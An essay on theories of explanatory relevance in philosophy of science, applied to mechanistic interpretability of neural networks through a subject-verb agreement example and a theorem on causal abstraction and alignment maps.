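Salmon developed such a theory in 1984. Hitchcock's *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (1995) explains it clearly before arguing that it fails.

A process, in Salmon's sense, is a path through space and time along which some properties continue, such as a moving ball or a moving shadow. The process is causal if it can transmit a mark, which is a change made at one point that persists further along without additional help. If a pitcher scuffs a baseball with sandpaper, the ball stays scuffed. A spot of light sweeping across a wall can't transmit a mark in this way, because a filter held in front of one patch of wall dims the spot only until it moves past that patch. A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and both are changed in a lasting way, as when two cars collide and dent each other. Salmon explains an event by tracing the causal processes and interactions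 that led to it.

Whether a process can carry a mark does not depend on anyone's interests, so this limit is objective, but it excludes too little. Hitchcock imagines a pool player who chalks her cue with blue chalk and hits the cue ball, which then knocks the eight ball into the corner pocket. The cue leaves a blue spot on the cue ball. Salmon's theory correctly identifies the cue striking the ball, the ball rolling, the collision and the eight ball rolling into the pocket. But it doesn't distinguish the cue ball's momentum, which mattered to the outcome, from its blue spot, which did not.

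We can't pick out the relevant properties by asking which ones make the rolling ball a causal process, because the spot and the momentum both do. The ball would have had neither without the cue, and it carried both across the table, so they are equally good as marks. Hitchcock concludes that relevance holds between properties of things, and that Salmon's network connects only the things.

In 1994 Salmon revised the theory to define a causal process as one that transmits a physical quantity, such as energy or momentum, that stays constant unless something interferes. This rules out the spot of chalk, but the cue ball also transmits electric charge and angular momentum, and according to Hitchcock only its linear momentum explains where the eight ball went. Hitchcock also considers whether Salmon could appeal to statistical relevance, since blue spots make no difference to how often such shots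 succeed. Salmon had kept a role for statistical relevance in his theory, but he treated it sometimes as something that causes explain and sometimes as evidence for causes, and he denied that causation consists in it.

The hexed salt example raises the same problem again, because a magician who touches the salt with a wand has causally interacted with it. The planets exert a gravitational pull on every newborn child, so an astrologer can also point to a physical connection.

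### Interventions

Momentum seems relevant in a way that chalk is not, because the eight ball might have stayed out with a different momentum but would still have gone in without the blue spot. Hitchcock points to the philosopher James Woodward, who had argued since 1979 that an explanation must help answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A law in an explanation should relate variables, so that putting in other values yields other outcomes. The chalk explanation fails this requirement because it wrongly implies that the player would have missed with a clean cue.

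Woodward and others later developed this idea into interventionism, which counts a factor as relevant to an outcome if intervening on the factor would change the outcome. An intervention is an idealised manipulation that changes one component of a system and leaves the others alone. *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, by Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, uses the standard formal version. A causal model has some variables that are set from outside, with a probability distribution over their values, and others that are determined by equations. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value.

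This gives a simple treatment of van Fraassen's tower. Let H be the tower's height, θ the elevation of the sun and L the length of the shadow, so that L = H / tan θ. When the sun is at 45°, tan θ is 1, so the 175-foot tower casts a 175-foot shadow. Setting H to 100 feet leaves the equation for L in place, so the shadow shrinks to 100 feet. Setting L to 100 feet, for example by shining a lamp on the far end of the shadow, replaces the equation for L, and the tower remains 175 feet tall. The tower's height is therefore relevant to the shadow's length, but not the other way round.

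The simple test needs refining. If two sparks are each enough to start a fire, removing either one would not prevent it, even though both contributed. Interventionists handle such cases by asking whether a factor would make a difference if certain other variables had particular values, which may not be their actual ones. They disagree about the details.

Interventionism also leaves a clear role for the audience. According to Harding and colleagues, "the house burned because the roof was thatched" is true if the thatch was an actual cause of the fire, whoever is listening. The answer is better the more it helps the listener achieve their goals.

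In their example, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the roof and the drought but not which of them can cause fires. He thinks it equally likely that only thatch matters, that only drought matters, that a fire needs both, or that either is enough. In fact, a fire needs both. Bob's own roof is thatched, and he is deciding whether to replace it. Replacing it has a payoff of 0. Keeping it has a payoff of −1 if thatch can contribute to fires and +1 if only drought matters.

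If someone tells Bob that the house burned because of the thatch, three possibilities remain, and keeping his roof has a payoff of −1 in all of them. If he hears that the drought caused the fire, three possibilities also remain, but keeping the roof has a payoff of +1 in one of them, so its expected payoff is −1/3. Replacing the roof is the better choice either way, but the margin is smaller after the drought answer, so a listener who sometimes fails to pick the best option is more likely to choose badly. The drought answer would be more useful to someone deciding whether to move somewhere wetter, although both answers are true for both listeners.

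Harding and colleagues observe that interventionism alone does not determine which counterfactual questions matter. In their account, the listener's goals help determine this. But in the formal framework they adopt, every causal model the listener considers has the same variables, and the framework does not specify how to choose them.

Relevance can change with the choice of variables. Suppose we describe Hitchcock's cue ball with a single variable whose two values are "blue and fast" and "white and slow". Setting it to "white and slow" makes the shot fall short, so the blue spot counts as part of what explains the eight ball's position. We can avoid this result by using separate variables for colour and speed. A rule of always preferring finer variables would cover this case, but it doesn't help us choose between two equally fine descriptions.

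The toy hidden state from the discussion of alignment maps is a case of this kind. In it, a positive difference *a* − *b* marks a plural subject. For the state (5, 1), we can ask whether the sum *a* + *b* is relevant to the verb.

- With the sum and the difference as variables, raising the sum to 12 and holding the difference at 4 gives (8, 4). The difference is still positive, so the verb stays plural and the sum is irrelevant.
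- With the sum and *a* as variables, raising the sum to 12 and holding *a* at 5 gives (5, 7). The difference is now −2, so the verb becomes singular and the sum is relevant.

Both pairs of variables describe the hidden state completely, and a researcher could carry out either intervention. The results do not depend on anyone's opinion. They differ because intervening on one variable leaves the other variable in its pair unchanged, and that other variable is different in each pair.

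Interventionism therefore makes relevance objective only once somebody has chosen the variables. This still improves substantially on leaving R unrestricted. Kitcher and Salmon's construction works by listing which facts are relevant, whereas someone who chooses variables still has to find out what happens when those variables change. How much of the original problem remains depends on how freely people may choose the variables.

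### More than one relevance relation

It may be a mistake to look for a single limit on relevance. Kitcher points out that problems of relevance also arise in mathematics, which has no causes. For example, one theorem is that a smooth function which is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other must equal zero somewhere in between. A drawing makes this obvious, since the curve has to cross the axis. The mathematician Bernard Bolzano accepted that the drawing was convincing but denied that it gave the reason for the theorem. He thought the reason should come from facts about numbers and functions. If he was right, the drawing is irrelevant for a reason unrelated to causes. Interventions don't help either, because nobody can make the theorem false to see what else would change.

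The philosopher Christopher Pincock argued in 2018 that even if causal and mathematical explanations involve different relevance relations, it doesn't follow that context decides what is relevant. Similarly, people can choose whether to ask which of two cities is further north or which is older, but their choice doesn't affect either city's latitude or age. The context of a why-question can select a relevance relation in the same way, without affecting which facts stand in that relation.

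This defence works only if people can't add to the list of genuine relevance relations whenever they like. Otherwise they could add the relation that pairs Aristotle's origins with the porch light. Kitcher suggests that much of the apparent variation between sciences and periods comes from differences in the questions. Before Darwin, biologists could explain a trait by its benefits because they took the benefits to reveal a creator's intentions. After Darwin, they still could, because the benefits gave information about natural selection. On Kitcher's reading, both explanations gave information about the trait's causal history, and people changed their minds only about what that history was. He admits that he has no strong argument that a single ideal underlies every science.

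### Applying the proposals to networks

Neural networks are an unusual test case because researchers can inspect their causal structure in full but have little accepted theory about what that structure computes. If accepted science fixes relevance, explaining why a model writes "are" after "The keys next to the counter" requires a theory of which internal factors matter. Linguistics offers grammatical number, but that is a theory about languages, and the researcher is trying to find out whether a particular network uses it. The network's arithmetic is well understood and rules out some factors. For example, a value that the later layers never use cannot affect the verb. But the arithmetic doesn't establish whether the relevant factor is the grammatical number of the subject or that of the first noun. By Lloyd and Anderson's standards, the proper answer to many questions about networks would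 be "I don't know".

On Railton's view, a mechanistic account has to give true information about the ideal text. The complaint about access is weaker here, because anyone who has the model can record every value it computes on the way from the sentence to the verb, so one level of the text is available in full. But Railton's text covers all levels of analysis, including whatever algorithm the arithmetic carries out, and a list of millions of numbers does not reveal that algorithm. An account in terms of grammatical number is meant to describe the algorithm, and it could be wrong even if every recorded value is right.

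Salmon's theory would require an account to trace the path from "keys" to the verb. That requirement is easy to meet and excludes very little, because in a typical language model most values in one layer contribute to most values in the next. Hitchcock's objection also applies here. The hidden state at "keys" carries the information that the noun is plural, and may also carry the information that the noun refers to small metal objects. Both travel along the same causal path, like the momentum and the blue spot, and the path alone does not show which one the choice of verb depends on.

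Pincock's position also requires specifying which relevance relation an account concerns. An answer about the training text and an answer about the hidden state can then both be correct, because the first concerns how the network came to be as it is and the second concerns how it produces a verb now. If two accounts of the hidden state disagree but use the same causal relation, they can't be reconciled in this way.

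Interventionism fits networks best, because interventions that are usually idealisations are routine experiments on a network. An interventionist account of the example has to specify its variables and the interventions it covers, and predict the verb after each intervention. But the only variables a network comes with are its individual neurons. The researcher introduces "the number of the subject" as a further variable, and it corresponds to something in the hidden state only under an alignment map. Until the researcher has chosen a map, it is unclear which values to change and which to hold fixed, so the claim that the subject's number determines the verb does not predict the result of any experiment on the hidden state.

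## What audience-relative accounts of networks leave to the audience

Someone who asks why a model writes "are" can choose the contrast, by asking why it wrote "are" rather than "is", or "are" rather than "were". They can also choose the level of detail, from a single direction in one layer to all of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. And they can choose the vocabulary, such as plural subjects for a linguist or coordinates for an engineer. Kitcher and Salmon did not object to such choices, which affect what question is being asked and how much of the answer is given. Explanation risks becoming arbitrary if the audience can also supply the relevance relation, or can settle for an answer that isn't true.

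Writers on explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, often want to give the audience a large role without making explanation arbitrary. For example, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes a correct answer from one that is good for a particular audience. It argues that explainable AI needs a theory of good answers, because much of the demand for explanations comes from what users can legitimately expect, and users have no use for an explanation they cannot follow. But it also calls for the theory to be "reasonably non-subjective". Later accounts differ mainly in where they look for limits on subjectivity.

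### How much truth an explanation needs

Philosophers of science have usually held that an explanation must be true, which they call the factivity condition. Páez (2020) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that nobody can meet this condition for a deep neural network. He says that even someone who knew all its weights could not trace a particular decision to particular causal paths through the hidden layers. He therefore proposes that researchers aim for understanding, which people can get from representations that are partly false. A subway map misstates the distances between stations and the routes of the tunnels, but it helps passengers understand the subway network better. It still has to show the right lines, stations and intersections.

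For a neural network, the counterpart of the map is a surrogate model, a simpler system that imitates the network's outputs over some range of inputs. A very small surrogate for the number-agreement model would be the rule "write 'are' if the noun before 'next' ends in *s*". It works for "keys" and "key" but fails for "children" and "boss". Páez, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, calls such models "true enough" for some purposes and not for others. The audience's purposes help determine how much error is acceptable. They also help determine the vocabulary and the level of detail, since a doctor who uses a network should not have to become a computer scientist to understand it.

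Páez is much less permissive than this may suggest. He wants a surrogate to be as faithful to the network as possible, with full disclosure of where it fails. He is also wary of explanations that only relate inputs to outputs, partly because designers are more likely to tailor these to what users expect. He says that van Fraassen's and Achinstein's pragmatic theories lack any sort of objectivity, so he cannot want his own pragmatic turn to lack it too.

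In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reject his starting point. They think networks are already explainable in the traditional sense, and that pragmatic conditions have no bearing on whether something is an explanation. One of their examples is an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms by breast density. To explain why it put an image in a certain class, we can list the values of the image, the weights and the connections, and deduce the output from them. This would be a poor explanation to give a patient, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that adding complexity to an explanation only makes it harder to understand, and never stops it from being an explanation. The audience matters at a later step, which they call interpretation, when somebody turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

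A pragmatist might object that an answer explains nothing if it gives nobody any understanding. Erasmus and colleagues reply that an explanation need not produce understanding, even though understanding requires an explanation. For example, students can often explain things they do not yet understand.

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a network's weights are a long list of particular facts about one artefact. This is a fair objection to calling the list a Hempelian explanation. His argument that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many different settings would predict equally well, is much weaker. Anyone with a copy of the network can read its weights, even if the training data don't determine them, so the argument applies at most to people who can see only the outputs.

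Páez also holds that talk of causes inside a network is only an analogy, because the process is mathematical. That is hard to reconcile with interchange interventions, in which replacing part of a hidden state changes the verb the network produces. He accepts that Woodward's interventionism would suit networks better than the accounts Erasmus and colleagues chose, although he thinks it also has problems.

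Páez leaves the most to the audience on how causal a surrogate has to be. He writes that it need only be "causal enough", and that context determines how much causal detail it should include. Scientists may need a detailed map of the causes, while other users may be content with a small decision tree and tolerate more spurious correlations, in which two things go together although neither affects the other.

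Páez ties understanding to success in using a system, so an audience cannot count just any belief as understanding. He cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that tested whether people could identify the decisive factor behind a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. Rule-based explanations helped people identify the factor but did not help them predict the advice. Participants could fail such a test even if they felt satisfied with the explanation. But the test only measures what people can say about the system's advice, and a surrogate model that helps them pass may still be wrong about the steps inside the network.

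### Letting the user supply the relevance relation

In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) build van Fraassen's relevance relation directly into their method. They observe that the designers of explainable AI usually choose the form of the explanation, such as a decision tree. They propose that the user should first specify what sort of explanation they want. This specification is the relevance relation R. The designer then builds an explainer, a program that produces answers of that sort for a given network and input.

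Taken by itself, this lets the audience choose the relevance relation R, which Kitcher and Salmon thought nobody should be free to choose. R need not be causal or logical, and Naik and Turán write that "no notion of truth is involved". They mention in a single sentence the objection that van Fraassen never specified what counts as a relevance relation, but they don't try to answer it. They admit that passing part of the problem to the user only postpones it.

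Their examples are more reassuring than the definition. Chemists use networks to classify molecules represented as graphs, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. If a chemist wants to know which part of a molecule was responsible for the classification, R is the relation between a graph and its parts. Every fragment satisfies R. A program called GNNExplainer then looks for a fragment, below some maximum size, that carries a lot of information about the network's output. The chemist decides that the answer should be a fragment, but the network's behaviour determines which one.

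Naik and Turán also want the explainer to be an accurate local proxy for the network, agreeing with it on inputs close to the one in question. If no explainer of the requested kind can do this, the designer may say so. These requirements don't come from the user, and they provide much of the constraint on explanations that R cannot.

In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues think that Naik and Turán took too little from van Fraassen. Van Fraassen holds that explanations draw on an accepted theory, and Müller and colleagues apply his standard for accepting a theory to theories of a network. Such a theory must agree with every output observed so far, predict new outputs well enough, and be revisable when a prediction is wrong. If several theories meet these requirements, the user may choose among them purely on usefulness.

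One program describes a network with rules that each cover a range of values for a few input features. The user can limit how many features a rule mentions, but can't keep a rule that conflicts with an observation. When a new input falls under a rule that gives the wrong output, the program breaks up that rule and builds others from the recorded inputs.

The paper acknowledges that agreement with outputs isn't enough, because quite different rules can imitate the same network. It therefore estimates separately which features mattered for each output, and builds the rules only from those. Whether the rules reflect the network's reasoning then depends on how accurate these estimates are, which the user's preferences can't settle either.

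### What an answer is worth to a listener

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, give the audience a large role, but the audience does not determine whether an answer is true. As with Bob's thatched roof, it affects only how useful a true answer is.

They measure that usefulness by comparing how well the listener does with and without the answer. Let *a* be an action the listener could take and U(*a*) its payoff in the situation as it actually is. The value of an answer *m* is then

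Goodness(*m*) = Σ π(*a* | *m*) U(*a*) − Σ π₀(*a*) U(*a*)

where each sum runs over all the listener's possible actions. π(*a* | *m*) is the probability that the listener takes action *a* after hearing *m*, and π₀(*a*) is the probability that they take it if nobody explains anything. A positive result means that the answer helped, and a negative one means that silence would have been better.

In one of their examples, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows his lateness is a cause. He also forgot Charlie's birthday the week before, and thinks there is an even chance that this contributed. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross. He will apologise for being late, but must decide whether to apologise for the birthday too. If the birthday contributed, apologising for both has a payoff of 1 and apologising only for lateness has a payoff of −1. If it didn't, the payoffs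 are reversed, because Bob would rather not bring it up.

Without an answer, Bob has no reason to prefer either apology, so he picks one at random and his average payoff is 0. Suppose the birthday did contribute.

- If Alice says "because you forgot the birthday", Bob apologises for both and gets 1. The answer is worth 1 − 0 = 1.
- If she says "because you were late", Bob assumes that she would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered. He apologises only for being late and gets −1, so the answer is worth −1 − 0 = −1.

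Both answers are true, since lateness was also a cause. If lateness had been the only cause, "because you were late" would have been worth 1. So the same true answer can be worth more or less depending on what the listener needs and what else the speaker could have said.

Often a speaker doesn't know what decision the listener faces, especially in science. For these cases, Harding and colleagues suggest a general goal of being able to change the fact in question. The listener picks one variable to intervene on and does well if changing it would often change the fact. For the number-agreement model, a good answer would help someone find the part of the network where an intervention most reliably changes the verb.

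Harding and colleagues respond to Kitcher and Salmon. In Hanson's car crash example, they say, the physician, the barrister and the others all cite parts of one causal model. The explanatory relation is always causal dependence, and only the usefulness of each part varies. If a court asked a physician who had seen the crash whether the driver was distracted, the physician would be wrong to start describing the victim's internal injuries, so the audience matters more than the speaker's profession. They add that a follower of van Fraassen could avoid the objection in the same way, by defining relevance in interventionist terms.

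They also criticise his criteria for grading answers. One criterion counts against an answer if a rival answer makes it irrelevant, and as they read it, this always favours causes later in a chain. In a network, that would mean explaining the verb by the last layer whenever possible, which would seldom tell anyone much.

The restriction to actual causes is essential, because the formula for goodness doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. Suppose an engineer wants to change the verb and has to decide which layer to edit. Someone tells her that a certain part of layer 10 controls the verb, when in fact a different part of that layer does. She replaces the whole hidden state at layer 10, so the verb changes anyway. The answer improved her payoff, so the formula gives it a positive value. The account counts the answer as false only because of a separate condition on what "because" means.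 Without that condition, the account would have the same problem as Jacovi and Goldberg's system of highlights, which helped its users while misdescribing the model.

### Precision, concepts and purpose

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that the best mechanistic explanation of a network depends on the concepts and expectations the interpreter starts with and on what the interpreter wants to do. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, but someone who has to guarantee that it is safe will need a more precise one.

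They endorse a remark by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that people can interpret a network only at some scale of precision, and add that somebody also has to choose how to measure precision. Even methods that seem to derive their components from the network alone involve prior assumptions. For example, researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a hidden state down into components without naming them in advance, but they still assume that only a few components are active at a time and that each corresponds to a straight direction.

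Ayonrinde and Jaburi set strict conditions on what counts as a mechanistic explanation. It has to concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that really exist, describe an unbroken chain of causes, and be open to refutation by evidence. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer, and not just its outputs, match the network's own. Their ideal is the "ur-explanation", an account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and they maintain that there is only one.

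The case that only one explanation of a network can succeed is weak. It adapts a well-known argument for scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Likewise, the argument goes, it would be a miracle if an explanation predicted what happens at every layer yet had little to do with how the network works. This is a reason to trust a successful explanation, but it doesn't show that a quite different one couldn't succeed as well.

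Their definition of faithfulness is also in some tension with their remarks about precision. Judging how closely two sets of numbers match requires a measure, and they accept that the choice of measure depends on the interpreter's values. Suppose a network has ten layers. One explanation is off by 2 units at every layer, and a second is exact at nine layers but off by 10 at the other. The second has the lower average error (1 against 2), but the first has the lower maximum error (2 against 10). An interpreter's purposes can therefore affect which explanation counts as more faithful, as well as which is more convenient.

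The interpreter still doesn't decide what happens in the network. Once people agree on a measure, they can calculate each explanation's errors, and preferring the explanation that does worse doesn't change the result. People who use different measures can still agree on what all the errors are.

### A prompt of twenty-three letters

Kitcher and Salmon's construction shows how much each set of limits can exclude. The prompt "The keys next to the counter" has 23 letters, and an asker might accept the number of letters in a prompt as relevant to the verb. If the topic and contrast class stay the same, "are" rather than "is", and the relevance relation R links them only to the fact that the prompt has 23 letters, then "The model wrote 'are' because the prompt has 23 letters" meets all van Fraassen's conditions for a direct answer, as the answer about Aristotle's origins did in the porch light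 example.

This answer is less silly than the one about Aristotle, because letter counts correlate somewhat with verb forms, since most English nouns add an *s* in the plural. "The key next to the counter" has 22 letters, and a competent model continues it with "is". Someone who tried only these two prompts might well conclude that the letter count determined the verb.

Finding out requires varying the letter count and the subject's number separately. A competent model still writes "are" after "The keys next to the computer", which has 24 letters. It writes "is" after "The key next to the computer", which has 23, the same as the original prompt. The following table compares the grounds available under each account for rejecting the asker's answer, assuming the model behaves this way.

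| Account | Left to the audience | Not left to the audience | Ground for rejecting the letter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Fraassen's formal definition | Contrast class and relevance relation | Truth of the answer's core | None, though the answer may get a low grade |
| Naik and Turán | Relevance relation | Agreement with the network on nearby inputs | No rule based on the count alone is accurate |
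| Páez | Vocabulary, detail and tolerable error | A reasonable fit, with its limits stated | The count gives wrong predictions |
| Müller and colleagues | Choice among theories that fit | Agreement with all observed outputs | One contrary output refutes it |
| Erasmus and colleagues | How to make an explanation understandable | What counts as an explanation | No true law links the count to the verb |
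| Harding and colleagues | Question, background knowledge and goals | Which factors are actual causes | Changing only the count leaves the verb as it was |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Concepts, precision and purpose | A causal and falsifiable account | The count plays no part in producing the verb |

Some of these grounds are more secure than others. Naik and Turán, Páez, and Müller and colleagues all rely on comparing an explanation with the network's outputs, so the result depends heavily on which prompts people try. The rule "23 letters, 'are'; 22 letters, 'is'" is right on both prompts about the counter. But once the prompts about the computer are included, no rule based only on the count can always be right, because it would have to give both verbs for 23 letters.

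Naik and Turán would have to decide whether those further prompts are near enough to count. Páez lets context set the tolerance for spurious correlations, so the rule might be true enough for someone who would only ever use the two prompts about the counter, even though it would still be wrong about why the model writes "are". Müller and colleagues are stricter, since a single contrary output forces a revision whatever the user thinks of it, but the asker's rule can stand until somebody runs a prompt like "The key next to the computer".

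Erasmus and colleagues can reject the answer that the model wrote "are" because the prompt has 23 letters, since it is false that the model writes "are" whenever a prompt like this has 23 letters. They have more trouble if someone adds the letter count to a full list of weights and input values, because the list still entails the output. In discussing the example of hexed salt, they hold that adding an irrelevant premise can make an explanation much worse without defeating it. They would therefore have to accept the list with the letter count as an explanation of the verb, though a worse one.

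Harding and colleagues reply more convincingly that the letter count doesn't cause the verb. Replacing "counter" with "computer" changes the count but not the verb. The causal claim is false even if the asker is certain that letters matter, or has a decision that depends on whether they do.

The reply does require a suitable choice of variables. Suppose the asker's causal model includes the letter count but not the subject's grammatical number, and the asker considers only the two prompts about the counter. The asker can then change the count only by replacing "keys" with "key", which also changes the verb. Leaving out the subject's number is the same mistake as describing Hitchcock's cue ball with a single variable for colour and speed. Adding a separate variable for the subject's number corrects it.

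Ayonrinde and Jaburi can also use evidence from inside the network. They adopt Harding's three conditions for saying that a hidden state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the network must use the information in its task, and an intervention must be able to make the network get the thing wrong. A researcher might well be able to recover the number of letters from a hidden state. But if removing that information makes no difference to the verb, the letter count doesn't help to explain the verb.

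None of these verdicts depends on letter counts being silly to care about. If a training text contained "are" only after prompts with an odd number of letters, a network might learn to use the count. A linguist who had ruled out letter counts in advance, because no theory of grammar mentions them, would then be wrong about that network. This is a reason to prefer experiments on the network to Lloyd and Anderson's appeal to accepted science, at least for deciding what a particular network does.

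### Choosing among causes and deciding what they are

Audience-relative accounts of networks combine two kinds of relativity that are easy to confuse. An audience may select among causal claims that are true regardless of the audience, much as Railton let people's interests select parts of an ideal explanatory text. Or the audience's standards may determine whether a causal claim is true.

One way to tell these apart is to ask whether answers for different audiences could belong to a single description of the network. The linguist's answer about grammatical number and the engineer's answer about a direction in a late layer could both belong to one. But if the asker says the verb depends on the number of letters and the linguist denies it, no description could include both claims. Suppose we change "counter" to "computer", which adds a letter, and both people see the same verb. If each claim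 were true relative to its own audience, that result would have no bearing on which was right.

Once the variables are fixed, Harding and colleagues allow only the selective sort of relativity. Bob's goals make one true answer better than another but do not affect what made Charlie cross. The same is mostly true of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, although an interpreter's choice of measure can affect how faithful an explanation counts as being.

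Páez does not fit neatly on either side. He claims only that a surrogate's falsity may not matter to its users, not that the surrogate becomes true because it suits them. This is reasonable as long as everyone treats the surrogate as a tool with known limits. The danger is that users will take "the model relies on the final *s*" as a report of what happens inside the network. That is a causal claim, and they can't support it by showing that the rule was good enough for their purposes.

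The audience has the power to decide what explains what only if the relevance relation is unrestricted. Naik and Turán's definition of R allows such a relation, but their accuracy requirement removes most of that power. Kitcher and Salmon's construction therefore succeeds against the definition but has much less force against Naik and Turán's method as described.

The letter count was an easy case because it is a property of the prompt, so anyone can change it by choosing another word, without an alignment map. But testing a claim about what a part of the hidden state encodes requires choosing such a map. Harding and colleagues take the variables as given, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the choice depends partly on the theory an interpreter brings to the network. An asker who is not allowed to choose the relevance relation could therefore still have a great deal of freedom in choosing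 the map.

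## The theorem that any network can be matched to any algorithm

A researcher must choose an alignment map before testing whether part of a hidden state encodes the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any invertible map is acceptable, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. This is the closest result in interpretability to Kitcher and Salmon's argument, though how close depends on how the proof works.

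### Matching interventions

Networks and algorithms are both systems of variables, with equations that compute each variable from earlier ones. Let Run(N) be the values that all the variables of a network N take when it runs, and let N_i be the network after an intervention i, which replaces some of the equations with fixed values. Suppose that τ translates states of the network into states of an algorithm A, and that ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. In the general definition that Geiger and colleagues start from, A is an abstraction of N if

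τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(A_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, we get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A stricter notion, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own separate set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that meets this standard. It uses two neurons to check whether two numbers x₁ and x₂ are equal. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other computes x₂ − x₁, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The two neurons have the same value only when the numbers are equal, so together they represent the variable "equal".

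Trained networks are seldom this tidy, so researchers use alignment maps. An alignment map φ turns a hidden state h into an equally long list of numbers, φ(h), whose entries are called latent variables. The researcher assigns one or more latent variables to each variable of the algorithm and leaves the rest unassigned. An interchange intervention on a variable copies its latent variables from the source's list into the base's, and the inverse map φ⁻¹ turns the mixed list back into a hidden state.

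The algorithm matches the network if the two give the same output after every such intervention, including those that change several variables at once. Sutter and colleagues consider only values that some input can produce. This requirement is weaker than matching every conceivable intervention, but it is the one researchers test in practice.

Researchers usually find φ with distributed alignment search. They decide in advance how many latent variables to assign to each of the algorithm's variables, then train φ on interchange interventions. This training rewards φ only for producing the outputs that the algorithm predicts, not for finding the variables that the network uses.

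### What the theorem assumes

The theorem states that a suitable alignment map exists for any algorithm A and network N that meet five assumptions.

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of inputs that can be any real numbers.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have this property with probability 1 when their weights are random.
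3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that makes the network give that output, without a tie for first place. This can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in layers that follow the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
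5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

The algorithm also has to solve the task, so "any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network. For example, no alignment map can match a network that does addition to an algorithm that does multiplication.

Within that limit, the algorithm can be strange. Suppose its only intermediate variable, ODD, records whether the prompt has an odd number of letters. The algorithm then counts the letters again. If the count agrees with ODD, it writes the verb that fits the subject, and otherwise it writes the wrong verb. In normal operation the two always agree, so the verb is always right. But if we change ODD, the verb switches between "is" and "are". Nobody would propose this as an explanation of how a language model chooses verbs, yet the theorem applies to it just as it does to the algorithm that uses the subject's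 number.

### How the proof builds the map

The construction is easiest to follow with a hidden state of just two numbers and four prompts:

- Prompt 1 is "The keys next to the counter", with 23 letters.
- Prompt 2 is "The key next to the counter", with 22.
- Prompt 3 is "The keys next to the computer", with 24.
- Prompt 4 is "The key next to the computer", with 23.

By the second assumption, each prompt has its own hidden state. Let φ send the hidden state of prompt 1 to the pair (1, 1), that of prompt 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Both latent variables now identify the prompt. We assign the first to ODD, because the prompt determines whether its number of letters is odd. The second stays unassigned and keeps a record of the base.

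Suppose prompt 1 is the base and prompt 3 is the source. Copying the first latent variable gives the mixed pair (3, 1). No prompt produces this pair by itself, so φ⁻¹ is not yet defined on it. The algorithm predicts "is" for this pair, because prompt 3 has an even number of letters and prompt 1 an odd number. By the third assumption, some hidden state makes the network write "is", so we let φ⁻¹ map (3, 1) to such a state. We do the same for every other mixed pair.

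If we had assigned the first latent variable to NUMBER, the grammatical number of the subject, the same pairs would have had different destinations. The table shows the verb each algorithm requires when prompt 1 is the base.

| Source | Mixed pair | Verb required if the variable is NUMBER | Verb required if the variable is ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 2 | (2, 1) | is | is |
| Prompt 3 | (3, 1) | are | is |
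| Prompt 4 | (4, 1) | is | are |

Because φ has to be invertible, no two mixed pairs can share a hidden state. If the prompts are countable, so are the mixed pairs. But a network's output probabilities change gradually as its hidden state changes, so any state that clearly gives "is" is surrounded by a region of states that also give "is". That region contains uncountably many states, so there are always enough unused ones. The proof then extends φ to the remaining hidden states. For algorithms with several steps, it goes through the network layer by layer and uses the spare latent variables to preserve information about earlier steps.

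The construction does not depend on how the network chooses its verbs. The network must give the right output when nobody intervenes, which is the fifth assumption, and the map supplies the rest of the match with the algorithm, much like a lookup table. The map does not have to be continuous, so it can send two nearly identical hidden states to very different latent variables.

The proof also treats the numbers in a network as having unlimited precision. In the example, one latent variable has to take a different value for every possible prompt. On a real computer, a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, far fewer than the number of English sentences. The theorem therefore describes an idealised network, and does not show that researchers could train such a map.

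### Why linear maps block the proof

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes each concept along a direction in the space of hidden states, or in a subspace spanned by several directions. Researchers who accept this hypothesis use linear alignment maps, usually rotations.

With a linear map, once we have chosen the directions, we can't also choose where the mixed states go, because arithmetic determines them for every pair of prompts. In the earlier two-number example, swapping the difference from (1, 3) into (5, 1) could only give (2, 4). We have to run the network from a mixed state to find out which verb it writes.

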